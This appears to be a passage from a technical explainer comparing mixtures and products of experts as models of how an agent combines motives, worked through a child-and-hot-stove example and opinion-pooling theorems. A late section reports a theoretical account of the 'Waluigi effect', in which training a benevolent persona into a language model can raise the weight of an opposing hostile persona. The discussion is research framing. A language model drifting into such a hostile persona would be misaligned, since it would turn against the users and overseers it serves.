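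Abstention also limits how strong a veto can be. Even if the active part of the safety motive gave the stove a probability of zero, the whole motive would still give it 0.1, and the child would reach for it 34% of the time. An agent designer who wants a reliable veto would need to keep the abstention probability very small, but then a mistaken motive could also block good actions. Similarly, when a hidden unit in the digit networks is off, it makes every pixel equally likely to be on or off, so it doesn't affect the image.

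### Two motives and a tree

A product can also fail when no expert is overconfident. Suppose an agent is heading for a tree and must choose a steering value, where −1 passes on the left, +1 passes on the right and 0 goes straight into the trunk. It has two motives, each a bell curve with variance 0.25, one centred on −1 and the other on +1. Cao and Fleet give the formulas for multiplying them. The precisions (1/variance) add, 4 + 4 = 8, so the product has variance 1/8. Its mean is the average of the two means weighted by precision, (4 × −1 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 0. The product is therefore centred on steering into the tree, with half the variance of either motive.

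If every value between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the trunk, an agent acting on either motive alone would hit it 16% of the time. So would an agent using an equal mixture, which keeps both routes. An agent using the product would hit it 84% of the time.

The result depends on the shape of the motives. The logarithm of a bell curve falls with the square of the distance from its centre, so the left-hand motive makes the tree, at distance 1, about 400 times as likely as the route on the right, at distance 2. The right-hand motive does the reverse. Only values near the trunk are reasonably likely under both motives. If the left-hand motive instead gave left, straight and right probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the right-hand motive were its mirror image, the product would be 0.49, 0.03 and 0.49, and the agent would nearly always miss the tree.

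Several changes to the experts restore the two routes:

- A third motive that makes every value between −0.5 and 0.5 a hundred times less likely brings the chance of a collision down to 5%, although the agent then usually passes close to the trunk.
- Abstention also works. If each motive abstains with probability 0.3, with the uniform part running from −3 to 3, the product has a peak near each route and hits the tree 20% of the time. In Hinton's lecture, such experts give a single sharp peak when their centres are close and several peaks when they are far apart.
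- Distributions with heavier tails do something similar. Hinton and Teh (2001), in *Discovering Multiple Constraints that are Frequently Approximately Satisfied*, use experts whose penalty for missing a target by v is log(1 + kv²), where k is a constant. The penalty rises quickly for small misses and slowly for large ones, so an expert that is already far from satisfied makes little difference between bad options. With k = 10, each route has about three times the density of the tree.

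Robots that learn from demonstrations of different routes can make the same mistake as the child who averaged two ways round a table. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *ODE Policy* that regression, which trains a policy to output one action close to the demonstrated ones, averages the demonstrations. *LeWAM* (2026) tested this with two doors between a fixed start and goal, where half of the demonstrations used each door. A policy that sampled its actions from a learned distribution used both doors. A policy trained on squared error to output a single action mostly chose the lower door and sometimes hit the wall. Regression doesn't multiply distributions, but for bell curves of equal variance, the average of their centres is also the centre of their product.

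*DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes an older robot architecture in which separate behaviours vote on each possible action, and an arbiter picks the action with the most support without averaging the behaviours' commands.

The tree example covers a single decision, but an agent that steers many times on the way may still avoid the trunk. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) constructs a case in which every action comes from a single bell curve, yet of 128 runs from the same start, some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. Small random deviations early on lead to different positions, and the average steering at those positions then pushes the runs further apart. The same could happen in the tree example if drifting left strengthened the left-hand motive. If both motives kept the same strength and preferred steering, the agent would keep heading for the trunk.

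### How the experts learn

Training a product means making the observed action more probable, as with a mixture. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log p(a | s) = Σ_i log p_i(a | s) − log Z(s)

where Z(s) is the rescaling total, 0.161 in the kitchen. Writing θ_i for the parameters of expert i, differentiation gives the learning rule in Hinton's paper:

∂ log p(a | s) / ∂θ_i = ∂ log p_i(a | s) / ∂θ_i − Σ_b p(b | s) ∂ log p_i(b | s) / ∂θ_i

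The first term raises the expert's score for the observed action. The second lowers its score for each action in proportion to the probability that the whole product gives that action. When these probabilities match how often the actions appear in the data, the two terms cancel on average and learning stops.

The second term contains the product's probabilities, so an expert cannot work out its update without the others, and the experts have to learn together. Suppose the data contain the three kitchen actions with frequencies 0.09, 0.76 and 0.15, and two motives separately learn to match them. Multiplying the motives and renormalising gives 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04. Raising each motive to the power one half before multiplying recovers the original frequencies exactly in this case. In his 1999 paper, Hinton proposed starting with separately trained experts raised to fractional powers. In his 2002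 paper, he reported that, in simulations, experts that specialised separately were much more likely to leave the product stuck in a poor solution. He got better results by starting all the experts at random with very vague distributions.

For images, the second term is a serious obstacle. An image of 16 × 16 black or white pixels has 2^256 possible versions, roughly 1 followed by 77 zeros, and the sum runs over all of them. One can estimate the sum from samples of the product, but getting a fair sample means running a random process for a long time, and the samples vary so much that they swamp the signal. Hinton's shortcut, contrastive divergence, starts the process at the data and runs it for one step:

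1. Take a real image.
2. For each expert separately, work out how probable it is that the expert was abstaining, given the image, and choose at random whether it abstains.
3. Multiply the distributions of the experts that are not abstaining, rescale, and sample a new image, the reconstruction.
4. Raise every expert's score for the real image and lower it for the reconstruction.

If the product already fits the data, reconstruction leaves the distribution of images unchanged and the updates cancel. If it doesn't, the reconstructions drift towards whatever the product wrongly favours, and the updates make those images less probable. The quantity that the procedure approximately reduces is

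KL(P⁰ ‖ P^∞) − KL(P¹ ‖ P^∞)

where P⁰ is the distribution of the data, P¹ that of the reconstructions, P^∞ the product's own, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

The shortcut leaves out one term of the exact derivative, the effect of the parameters on the reconstructions. Hinton tested how much this matters on small networks with random weights and data, where he could compute everything exactly. The update almost always reduced the contrastive divergence, and in a test of 1,000 networks it made the data less probable in only two. In a 2013 lecture, he pointed out that if the product gives high probability to something far from all the data, the reconstructions never reach it, so nothing lowers its score.

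An agent choosing among a few actions doesn't need the shortcut. The child's sum has three terms, and a language model already sums over its whole vocabulary each time it applies softmax. Hinton and Teh also tried to keep the sums small for images by predicting one variable at a time from the rest, so that each sum covered only that variable's values. They got no impressive results, and the method seemed considerably slower than contrastive divergence. If an agent's motives score whole plans, the sum becomes large again. Twenty steps with three possible actions each make about 3.5 billion plans.

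### Equal credit, unequal learning

Suppose each motive has its own logit for every action. The learning rule then changes a motive's logit for action b by 1 − p(b | s) if b is the observed action and by −p(b | s) if it is not. Neither expression depends on the motive, so every motive receives the same update. If a teacher shows the child asking an adult, the juice and safety motives' logits both rise by 0.24 for asking and fall by 0.09 for the stove and 0.15 for walking away. In the equal mixture, by contrast, the safety motive received twice as much credit as the juice motive for the same action.

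The contrast is larger for mistakes. With the same rewards as before (−1 for the stove, +1 for asking and 0 for walking away), the product's average reward is 0.67. If the child reaches for the stove, the advantage is −1.67, and both motives' logits for the stove fall by 1.53 times the learning rate. The mixture assigned 97% of the credit for that action to the juice motive, whereas the product corrects both motives equally, even though the safety motive gave the stove a probability of only 0.02.

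These updates never change the difference between two motives' logits, so motives in a product differ only if they start differently, receive different inputs or have different forms. For example, one motive may be able to abstain. If the safety motive can abstain, the probability that it was active is 0.12 when the child reaches for the stove and 0.77 when the child asks an adult. The updates to its active part are multiplied by these probabilities.

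A motive can receive the same updates as the others and still not learn to behave well alone. The change in a logit depends on the probability the whole product gives the action, so when one motive strongly vetoes an action, the others learn little about it. Suppose the safety motive gives the hot stove 0.0001 and splits the rest evenly. The child then reaches for the stove about once in 2,000 choices. Each time the child does something else, the juice motive's logit for the stove falls by about 0.0005. If the juice motive were learning alone, the same observation would lower it by 0.70. If later training weakened the safety motive, the juice motive's logit for the hot stove would still be almost as high as at the start.

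## Products whose experts are weighted by context

In a plain product, the safety motive keeps the child away from the stove even when the stove has been off since yesterday. Putting a gate over a mixture would let the child take the cup on those days, but the safety motive would then lose its veto on days when the stove is hot. A context-weighted product keeps the multiplication and lets the context decide how strongly each motive counts:

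π(a | s) = (1 / Z(s)) Π_i p_i(a | s)^{g_i(s)}

Here g_i(s) is an exponent of zero or more that the context sets for expert i, and dividing by Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Any positive number raised to the power zero is 1, so an expert with an exponent of zero multiplies every action's score by 1. A motive can therefore veto an action only when the context gives it an exponent above zero.

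With the juice motive's exponent fixed at 1, the child's policy depends on the safety motive's exponent as follows:

| Safety exponent | Take juice from the hot stove | Ask an adult for juice | Walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

An exponent of 0 gives the juice motive alone, and an exponent of 1 gives the full product. In every row, asking is five times as likely as walking away. This is the juice motive's ratio, and the product preserves it because the safety motive gives both actions equal probability. The gated mixture did not preserve it, because raising the safety motive's weight lowered the juice motive's.

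An exponent of 0.5 flattens one motive's distribution in the same way that a temperature of 2 flattens a whole policy. A positive exponent cannot soften an absolute veto, though, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A motive that gives the stove a probability of exactly zero blocks it completely, even with an exponent of 0.01.

Cao and Fleet used this formula to combine their 512 experts. They set each exponent by how much the training data had narrowed that expert's prediction at the given input, so an expert that had seen nothing relevant got an exponent of zero. The weighted product beat both the plain product and a mixture in all nine combinations of three problems and three ways of building the experts, on squared error and on the score that penalises misplaced confidence. The mixture's gate used the same measure as the exponents, so the result is little evidence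 about how a mixture with a trained gate would compare. The exponents also summed to one at every input, which by itself removes much of the plain product's overconfidence.

In robotics, *Hierarchical Policy Blending As Optimal Transport* (2022) sets each expert's exponent according to the robot's state, and *MCP* (2019) does the same for Gaussian policies.

### Adding logits multiplies experts

Write z_i(s, a) for expert i's logit for action a. Taking the logarithm of the context-weighted product and then exponentiating gives:

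log π(a | s) = Σ_i g_i(s) log p_i(a | s) − log Z(s) = Σ_i g_i(s) z_i(s, a) − C(s)

π(a | s) = exp(Σ_i g_i(s) z_i(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Σ_i g_i(s) z_i(s, b))

C(s) collects everything that does not depend on the action, including each expert's own softmax total, and cancels in the second line. An agent can therefore multiply the experts by scaling each expert's logits by its exponent, adding them up and applying softmax once. The juice motive's logits are 2.64, 1.61 and 0, and the safety motive's are 0, 3.2 and 3.2. Halving the safety logits and adding gives 2.64, 3.21 and 1.60, and softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.32, 0.57 and 0.11.

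Conversely, a network whose final scores are a sum of separate contributions is already a product of experts in form. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, fit this description. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that every component adds its output to a running total, which a linear map converts into logits. (Many models rescale the total first, but by the same factor for every component.) Attention heads are the components that gather information from earlier words, and *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) states as a theorem that adding their logits gives the normalised product of their distributions. Lee and colleagues make the same point about any additive split of the logits.

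Such a network needs no separate gate because each component's logits already depend on the context. A component that adds nothing to the logits in some context contributes a uniform distribution, which is the same as having an exponent of zero. But nobody can read the exponents off the network, because an expert with an exponent of 2 is indistinguishable from a sharper expert with an exponent of 1, and there are many ways to factorise the same policy.

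The components are also not necessarily motives in the sense used so far. In a layered network, later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input, so switching some off changes what the others do. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) tested this on two image-recognition networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, whose layers also add to a running total. Summing the logits from runs with only some branches active did not recover the full network's logits, and neither did averaging them or subtracting a baseline first. The sums counted shared effects repeatedly, so an exact reconstruction has to subtract the overlaps. For two parts A and B, the joint effect is the output with both, minus the output with A alone, minus the output with B alone, plus the output with neither. Unless this is zero, multiplying two motives measured in isolation will not recover the agent's policy.

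In Sudoku, vetoes depend on context. A digit can go in a cell only if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box, so any of the three can rule it out. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a small transformer on worked solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, and it solved 97.5% of unseen ones. Many of its middle-layer attention heads concentrate on particular boxes, rows or columns. They lower the logits of digits already present there and raise the logits of missing ones, so the digits a head suppresses change with the puzzle.

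To check that the network used this information, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited its internal state to record a digit as already present in the row, column and box of the cell it was about to fill. At the fourth layer, the edit lowered that digit's logit by about 25 on average, from about 17. With the other logits unchanged, a drop of 25 divides the digit's odds by about 70 billion, so a soft veto can be absolute for practical purposes. The edit triggered all three constraints at once and the later layers reacted to it, so the drop of 25 doesn't measure the strength of any single head.

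A veto can also be too weak. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had one natural one-word answer, and told it not to use that word. The model still used the word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more.

Rana then looked at the model's last layer for the prompts with a probability of 0.8 or more. Where the model broke the rule, the layer's feed-forward part (the part that processes each position separately) added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit and attention subtracted 0.8. Where the model obeyed, the feed-forward part added 9.7 and attention subtracted 1.2. Without the instruction, the two groups of prompts gave the word almost the same probability, 0.94 and 0.93, so the instruction probably worked partly by weakening the feed-forward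 push. The two parts' contributions therefore don't cleanly separate the urge to say the word from the prohibition, which may be stronger than attention's small subtractions suggest.

### Four models side by side

The table compares the two kinds of product with hard routing to a single expert and with a soft mixture, the gate's weighted average.

| | Can one motive force an action? | Can one motive forbid an action? | Can a compromise win? | What if every motive is silent? |
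|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard routing | Yes, if the router picks it | Only if the router picks it | Only if the chosen motive prefers it | Cannot happen, because the router always picks one |
| Soft mixture | It can keep the action's probability at or above its weight times its own probability | Not unless it has nearly all the weight | Yes, if its average probability is highest | Cannot happen, because the weights sum to one |
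| Plain product | Only by vetoing every alternative | Yes | Yes, if no motive strongly opposes it | Motives have no off switch, but if all are uniform the choice is uniform |
| Context-weighted product | Only by vetoing every alternative while active | Yes, while active | Yes, if no active motive strongly opposes it | Uniform choice, unless there is a default policy |

A motive can nearly force an action in a product by giving it almost all of its probability. If the juice motive gave the stove 0.98 and each other action 0.01, the child would reach for the stove with probability 0.67 even with the safety motive at full strength.

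*Products of Weighted Logic Programs* (2010) describes the most probable option in a product as the one "least objectionable to all experts". Asking an adult is the most probable choice for this reason. The same tendency sent the agent with two opposed bell-curve motives into the tree, and Cao and Fleet note that a weighted product of bell curves still has only one peak. Context can help by giving one motive more weight. With the same two motives as before, the peak moves off the trunk once one exponent is more than three times the other.

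Hard routing is the context-weighted product with one exponent at 1 and the rest at 0, and the plain product has every exponent at 1. A soft mixture is a different rule, but it can give the same policy in a single situation. For example, exponents of 0.20 for juice and 0.07 for safety give the three actions probabilities of 0.36, 0.37 and 0.27, the same as the equal mixture. If the safety motive's probability for the stove then fell to zero, a child following the product would never reach for it, but one following the mixture would do so almost as often as before.

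### When every motive is silent

If all the exponents are zero, every action gets the same probability, so the child reaches for the hot stove a third of the time and a language model picks words at random from its whole vocabulary. Low exponents cause a milder version of the problem. With the juice motive at 0.1 and the safety motive off, the three probabilities are 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29, so a child who barely wants juice acts almost at random instead of ignoring the cup.

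The same difficulty arises in opinion pooling, the study of how to merge several people's probabilities into one set. Dietrich and List argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) that a uniform result is reasonable when uniform opinions come from people with no background information in common. If they do share background information, the product should include another factor that keeps this information from being counted once per person. When n people all start from the same distribution p, that factor is proportional to 1/p^(n−1).

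Deisenroth and Ng (2015), in *Distributed Gaussian Processes*, apply the correction to experts with exponents. In the notation for policies, with π₀ as the default policy:

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s)^{1 − Σ_i g_i(s)} Π_i p_i(a | s)^{g_i(s)} = π₀(a | s) Π_i (p_i(a | s) / π₀(a | s))^{g_i(s)}

When every exponent is zero, the agent follows the default policy π₀. Otherwise, each active motive moves the agent away from π₀ by an amount that depends on that motive's exponent.

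*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) derives the same formula from reinforcement learning. Suppose training gives a language model a reward r(x, y) for its response y to a prompt x, and a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from a reference model. The best policy is then proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r / β). Adding rewards inside the exponential multiplies the resulting policies, so a model trained on a weighted sum of rewards should match a weighted product of models trained on each reward separately, with the reference model as the default. In experiments on maths problems, this product came close to a directly trained model on both accuracy and response length, while each single expert matched the directly trained model on at most one. The exponents were the same for every prompt, so the experiments support the product and the default but do not test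 gating by context.

Hamidieh and colleagues multiply the models' probabilities one token at a time, which only approximates a product over whole responses. The difference could matter for an agent's plans. Suppose the child first chooses between the kitchen and the garden, and each motive gives the two equal probability. In the kitchen the motives disagree as before, and in the garden they agree completely. Multiplying their probabilities at each step sends the child to the kitchen half the time, but multiplying them over whole plans does so only 14% of the time, because the later disagreement counts too.

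A default also changes how strong a veto is. Suppose that, when no motive is active, the default gives the stove a probability of 0.05, asking 0.15 and walking away 0.80. With both motives at 1, the formula gives the stove 0.25, up from 0.09 without a default. The safety motive gives the stove 0.02, only a little below the default's 0.05, so it now counts as mild opposition. If the default were instead one more expert that is always active, the stove would fall to 0.02, but the child would then often walk away even with only the juice motive active. The formula makes sense if every motive already includes the default, and the extra expert makes sense if the default is a separate habit.

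### Counting one motive several times

In the plain product, four copies of the juice motive outweighed one safety motive. The usual remedy is to normalise the exponents so that they sum to one. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting a member of such a pool into parts leaves the result unchanged, as long as the parts together reproduce the member and their weights sum to its weight. With juice and safety weighted 0.5 each, the child reaches for the stove with probability 0.19. The probability is the same with four juice motives at 0.125 each and safety still at 0.5.

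Making the exponents sum to one is not enough if the duplicate motives haven't been identified. If five motives each have an exponent of 0.2 but four of them are copies of the juice motive, the child's probability of reaching for the stove rises to 0.49.

Dietrich and List argue that averaging the logarithms of people's opinions suits people who have seen the same evidence, while multiplying the opinions suits people whose evidence is private. By that rule, two safety motives that both respond to the glowing burner should have exponents that sum to one. If one responds to the glow and the other to the memory of an adult cooking a minute ago, each should have an exponent of one, and the child should be more careful than either motive alone would suggest.

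The same question comes up within a single motive. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, an online post, gives an imaginary doughnut-loving shard 10 units of bidding power when there is a doughnut in the room and 5 when there is one next door. The post raises the question of whether, with doughnuts in both places, the numbers should add, giving 15, or multiply, giving 50, and suggests that each extra doughnut should probably count for less. If the bids were exponents, a motive that favors eating by 2 to 1 would favor it by about 33,000 to 1 with a bid of 15 and about a million billion to 1 with a bid of 50.

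Normalising the exponents to sum to one limits each motive's influence. A safety motive with an exponent of 0.5 can cut the stove's odds by a factor of 5 at most, compared with 24.5 at full strength, and any increase in one motive's exponent must again be offset by decreases in the others. Deisenroth and Ng found that equal exponents summing to one make predictions too cautious where the experts have good data. Hamidieh and colleagues had a similar problem when their experts pushed in unrelated directions. The averaged pushes partly cancelled, so they had to scale the combination up to move as far from the reference model as direct training did.

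### When the weights are wrong

If the safety motive's exponent depends on the stove's glow, the veto fails when the stove is hot but not glowing, much as it did under a bad gate. At an exponent of 0.1, the child reaches for the cup with probability 0.63. The safety of a weighted product therefore depends on the signal that sets its exponents. Cao and Fleet acknowledge a gap in theirs, since an expert that has learned something about an input may still be wrong, even though one that has learned nothing is safe to ignore.

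Recovery from the mistake can be easier than in a mixture. Differentiating the logarithm of the policy with respect to an exponent gives:

∂ log π(a | s) / ∂g_i = log p_i(a | s) − Σ_b π(b | s) log p_i(b | s)

The right-hand side compares how probable the chosen action is under expert i with how probable the agent's actions are under that expert on average. Because this difference is not multiplied by g_i, the exponent can recover from zero. If the safety motive's exponent is zero and the child touches the stove, the exponent moves by about 0.96 for each unit of advantage, and it rises because a burn has a negative advantage. In the mixture, a safety motive with a weight of 0.001 moved by about 0.001. The benefit disappears if the network computes each exponent with a function that flattens out near zero, as softmax does.

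The inactive motive's logits don't change, because their updates are proportional to its exponent, which is zero. The child's idea of what is dangerous stays the same, and only the conditions that activate it change. If those conditions don't distinguish hot stoves from cold ones, the exponent rises for both, and the child also becomes wary of cold stoves.

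## Which combination leaves every motive better off

Even when context decides how much each motive counts, the motives can be either averaged or multiplied. One way to compare the two rules is to treat the motives as members of a group and ask whether each does better, by its own standard, under the group's rule than by acting alone. The literature on opinion pooling compares the same two rules, and *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys its early work.

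### Linear and logarithmic pools

In this literature, a weighted average of distributions is a linear pool and a weighted product is a logarithmic (or geometric) pool. In both, the members' weights β_i are nonnegative and sum to one. A gated mixture is a linear pool whose weights vary with the situation, and a logarithmic pool is a context-weighted product whose exponents sum to one. Dietrich and List's examples of pooling include a person whose conflicting "selves" disagree about how safe mountaineering is.

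The main property of a linear pool is eventwise independence, which means that the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List report a theorem that, with at least three possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that have this property and also leave a unanimous opinion unchanged. Suppose the safety motive still gives the hot stove 0.02 but now gives walking away 0.97 and asking only 0.01. Neither motive's probability for the stove has changed, so an equal linear pool still gives it 0.36. An equal logarithmic pool raises it from 0.19 to 0.30, because the safety motive now gives asking too little probability for it to be an acceptable compromise.

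Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* shows that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only pool that gives the same result whether the members update on shared evidence before or after pooling. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) call such rules "externally Bayesian" in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*. Suppose the child notices that the adult is on the phone, which halves each motive's probability of asking before rescaling. The equal logarithmic pool then gives the stove a probability of 0.26 in either order. The linear pool gives it 0.44 if the motives pool first and 0.41 if they update first.

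Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way of using evidence. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, find restrictive conditions under which using Bayes' rule to update on other people's opinions as evidence gives the same result as a logarithmic pool. These arguments apply only partly to motives, since a wish for juice isn't an opinion that could turn out true or false.

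Hinton's 2002 paper adds a point about accuracy. If T is the true distribution, a logarithmic pool p is at least as close to it as its members are on average:

KL(T ‖ p) ≤ Σ_i β_i KL(T ‖ p_i)

The gap between the two sides is −log Z, where Z is the pool's rescaling total. It is never negative because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. For the juice and safety motives with equal weights, Z is 0.62 and the gap is 0.47, whatever the truth T is. Linear pools satisfy the same inequality, but their gap depends on T. It is 0.06 if the child always asks an adult, 0.55 if the child always walks away and 1.11 if the child always reaches for the stove. The logarithmic pool is therefore more accurate when the truth is a compromise, and the linear pool is more accurate when the truth is something to which one member gave a very low probability.

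### What a motive gains by joining

Lee and colleagues apply pooling to the parts of an agent. A sub-agent's welfare is the average log-probability that it would itself have given to whatever the agent does. Its gain from joining a pool p is:

Δ_i = Σ_a p(a) log p_i(a) − Σ_a p_i(a) log p_i(a)

The first sum is the member's welfare when the pool acts, and the second is its welfare when it acts alone. In the kitchen, both motives lose under every rule so far:

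| | Juice motive's gain | Safety motive's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal linear pool | −0.70 | −1.09 |
| Equal logarithmic pool | −0.85 | −0.54 |
| Plain product | −0.80 | −0.21 |

No other rule could make both motives better off. The safety motive gains only if the stove's probability falls below 0.02. The child would then nearly always ask or walk away, which gives the juice motive a welfare of at most −1.37, compared with −0.75 on its own. Lee and colleagues prove that such groups exist at every size. In their example, each member has its own favourite outcome and puts almost no probability on anyone else's, so at least one member loses whatever positive weights are chosen.

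The gain can also be written with entropies, where H measures how random a distribution is:

Δ_i = H(p_i) − H(p) − KL(p ‖ p_i)

The last term is never negative, so a member gains only if the pool is less random than the member alone, and by enough to make up for how much their two distributions differ.

### Why averaging always costs someone

An average of different distributions is more random than its members are on average. In the weighted sum of the members' gains under a linear pool, the entropy terms therefore add up to a negative number, and the KL terms lower the sum further, so at least one member must lose. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to random dictatorship, since a member can do very badly when the draw picks another whose preferences clash with its own.

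The proof assumes that every member has a positive weight and that the weights are fixed, so it covers one situation at a time. A gate that changes the weights between situations can leave every motive better off on average. Suppose that at the stove, the child's safety motive gives keeping away a probability of 0.99 and the juice motive gives it 0.6. At the fridge, the juice motive gives opening the door a probability of 0.99 and the safety motive gives it 0.6. If the gate puts all the weight on the safety motive at the stove and on the juice motive at the fridge, each motive loses nothing where it has all the weight and gains 0.16 where the other does, for an average gain of 0.08.

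This works only if the gate gives nearly all the weight to one motive. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the average gain falls to 0.03, and with 0.9 and 0.1, both motives lose 0.02. The motives must also favor the same action in each situation, and in the original kitchen they don't.

### Two options and three

A logarithmic pool cannot help everyone either when there are only two options. If member i gives one option probability x_i and the pool gives it x, the gain simplifies to:

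Δ_i = (x − x_i) log(x_i / (1 − x_i))

With weights that sum to one, x always lies between the members' probabilities. Suppose one motive would ask an adult with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, and the only alternative is to grab the cup. The equal pool asks with probability 0.79, so the first motive loses 0.25 and the second gains 0.08. If the two motives prefer different options, both lose.

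The restriction on the weights matters here because a plain product can give a probability outside the range of its members' probabilities. It multiplies their odds of 9 and 1.5 to get 13.5, or a probability of 0.93, and the two motives gain 0.07 and 0.13.

With three or more options, a logarithmic pool can leave everyone better off even when its weights sum to one. Lee and colleagues construct groups in which every member strongly favours one shared option, gives a small probability to a private second choice and gives almost none to the private choices of the others. With two members and a small probability of 0.1, their recipe might describe a child with an impatient motive and a shy one:

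| | Take juice from the hot stove | Ask an adult for juice | Walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient motive | 0.100 | 0.899 | 0.001 |
| Shy motive | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.100 |
| Equal linear pool | 0.051 | 0.899 | 0.051 |
| Equal logarithmic pool | 0.011 | 0.978 | 0.011 |

The impatient motive's utilities for the three actions are −2.30, −0.11 and −6.91. Their average is −0.33 under the motive's own probabilities, −0.20 under the logarithmic pool (a gain of 0.13) and −0.56 under the linear pool (a loss of 0.23). The shy motive's averages are the same by symmetry. Each motive nearly rules out the other's second choice, so the logarithmic pool puts more probability on their shared first choice than either motive does alone.

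Two further theorems describe when this happens. First, near-copies of one motive cannot all gain, because when the members differ only slightly from the pool, their weighted gains cancel to a first approximation. Second, if a policy can be split so that every member gains, so can any policy close enough to it.

### Reading motives off behaviour

Inferring an agent's motives from its behaviour means working backwards from the pooled policy to the sub-agents behind it. Lee and colleagues prove that many different sets of sub-agents can produce the same policy. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can be produced exactly by pooling sub-agents that all differ from each other and from the policy. This holds for any number of sub-agents from two upwards and any weights with at least two above zero.

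The proof chooses all but one of the sub-agents freely and solves for the last. With two equal weights, the last one is proportional to p(a)² / p_2(a), where p is the observed policy and p_2 is the freely chosen partner. The equal logarithmic pool of juice and safety can serve as the observed policy. A motive that wants the hot stove 90% of the time fits it just as well:

| | Take juice from the hot stove | Ask an adult for juice | Walk away |
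|---|---|---|---|
| Observed policy | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Juice motive | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Safety motive | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Alternative: stove-loving motive | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Alternative: its partner | 0.005 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

An observer could also fix several motives in advance, based on a favourite theory, and still find others that complete the set. Watching the child in more situations doesn't help by itself, because the same construction works separately in each one. The observer needs either evidence from inside the agent or a further assumption, such as that a motive keeps the same preferences from room to room.

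A mixture's behaviour also leaves its motives ambiguous, but less so. If the child reaches for the stove 19% of the time, a motive with half the weight can give that action a probability of at most 0.38, because no other motive can veto it. A product has no such limit, since one motive can cancel another's preference. If an agent's motives are multiplied and it almost never does something dangerous, it might have no motive to do it, or a strong one that another motive holds in check.

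Whether every motive benefits also depends on how the agent is divided. Lee and colleagues show that an agent can gain from joining a pool while one of its own sub-agents loses. They divide the agent into two parts. One almost rules out some outcome, and the other compensates so that the pool's behaviour stays the same. The first part then suffers heavily whenever that outcome occurs. So even if all of a person's motives benefit under one division, they may not under another.

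### Strengthening a benevolent persona

Lee and colleagues use the same mathematics to explain what they call the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to have a good trait, such as helpfulness, can make it easier to get the opposite trait out of it. The effect is named after the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi.

In their model, the language model is a logarithmic pool of personas, and training changes the personas' weights. Each persona has a profile v_i(a), its log-probability for each output minus the average of those log-probabilities under the pool. Two personas oppose each other if their profiles tend to have opposite signs on the outputs that the model produces. Suppose training raises the benevolent persona's weight by δ but keeps the whole model's profile within a distance ε of where it started. If exactly one persona opposes the benevolent one,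 and no persona on the benevolent side loses weight, the opposing persona's weight must rise by at least about:

(δ‖v_H‖² − ε‖v_H‖) / |⟨v_W, v_H⟩|

where H is the benevolent persona, W the opposing one, ‖v‖ the size of a profile and ⟨v_W, v_H⟩ a measure of how far two profiles agree. If the two profiles are mirror images of size 1, raising the benevolent weight by 0.1 with a limit of 0.02 forces the opposing weight up by at least 0.08.

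The result depends mostly on the limit on change. If one push grows while the total must stay nearly the same, something has to counteract it. With a limit of 0.1 or more, the bound in the example falls to zero, and the benevolent persona can make the model more benevolent without anything counteracting it. Developers usually train a persona into a model to change its behaviour, but the theorem covers cases where they raise the persona's weight while keeping the behaviour nearly the same.

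A second theorem supports deliberately bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it. For a small change of fixed size, the largest possible reduction in the probability of bad outputs depends on which directions of change are available to the trainer. Bringing out a new persona adds a direction, so this maximum grows whenever the new direction affects the probability of bad outputs.

The proof would work just as well if the new direction came from a benevolent persona, as long as the existing directions did not already span it. Only the final change counts against the limit, and there is no penalty for the stage at which the model is hostile. The paper's results are mainly theoretical, so it is unclear whether the method would help a real model.

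### What the results assume

The welfare measure equates what a motive values with what it tends to do. The paper also proves a result without this assumption, for a group whose members nearly always produce one outcome but value another. An everyday example would be a motive to fall asleep that keeps a person awake with worry. Pooling helps every member of that group, but an equal linear pool would help them exactly as much as the logarithmic one, because both give every outcome the same probability. The theorem against linear pools therefore depends on the assumption that motives tend to produce what they value.

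Comparing the pool with each motive acting alone also overstates the benefit of pooling. The impatient motive gains 0.13 by pooling with the shy one, but it would gain 0.20 by acting alone at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.23 by always taking its most probable action. Part of the gain from pooling comes from a sharper distribution over actions, which a motive could also have alone. If each motive acting alone always took its most probable action, no rule for combining them could leave any of them strictly better off.

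Most of the theorems also assume that every member gives every outcome a positive probability, which excludes absolute vetoes. If vetoes are allowed, a logarithmic pool can reproduce a policy only if the outcomes with positive probability are exactly those that no active member vetoes. An observer could then learn a little about the agent's motives from its behaviour, since no active motive absolutely forbids an action the agent sometimes takes. In practice, though, an observer cannot tell a probability of zero from a very small one.

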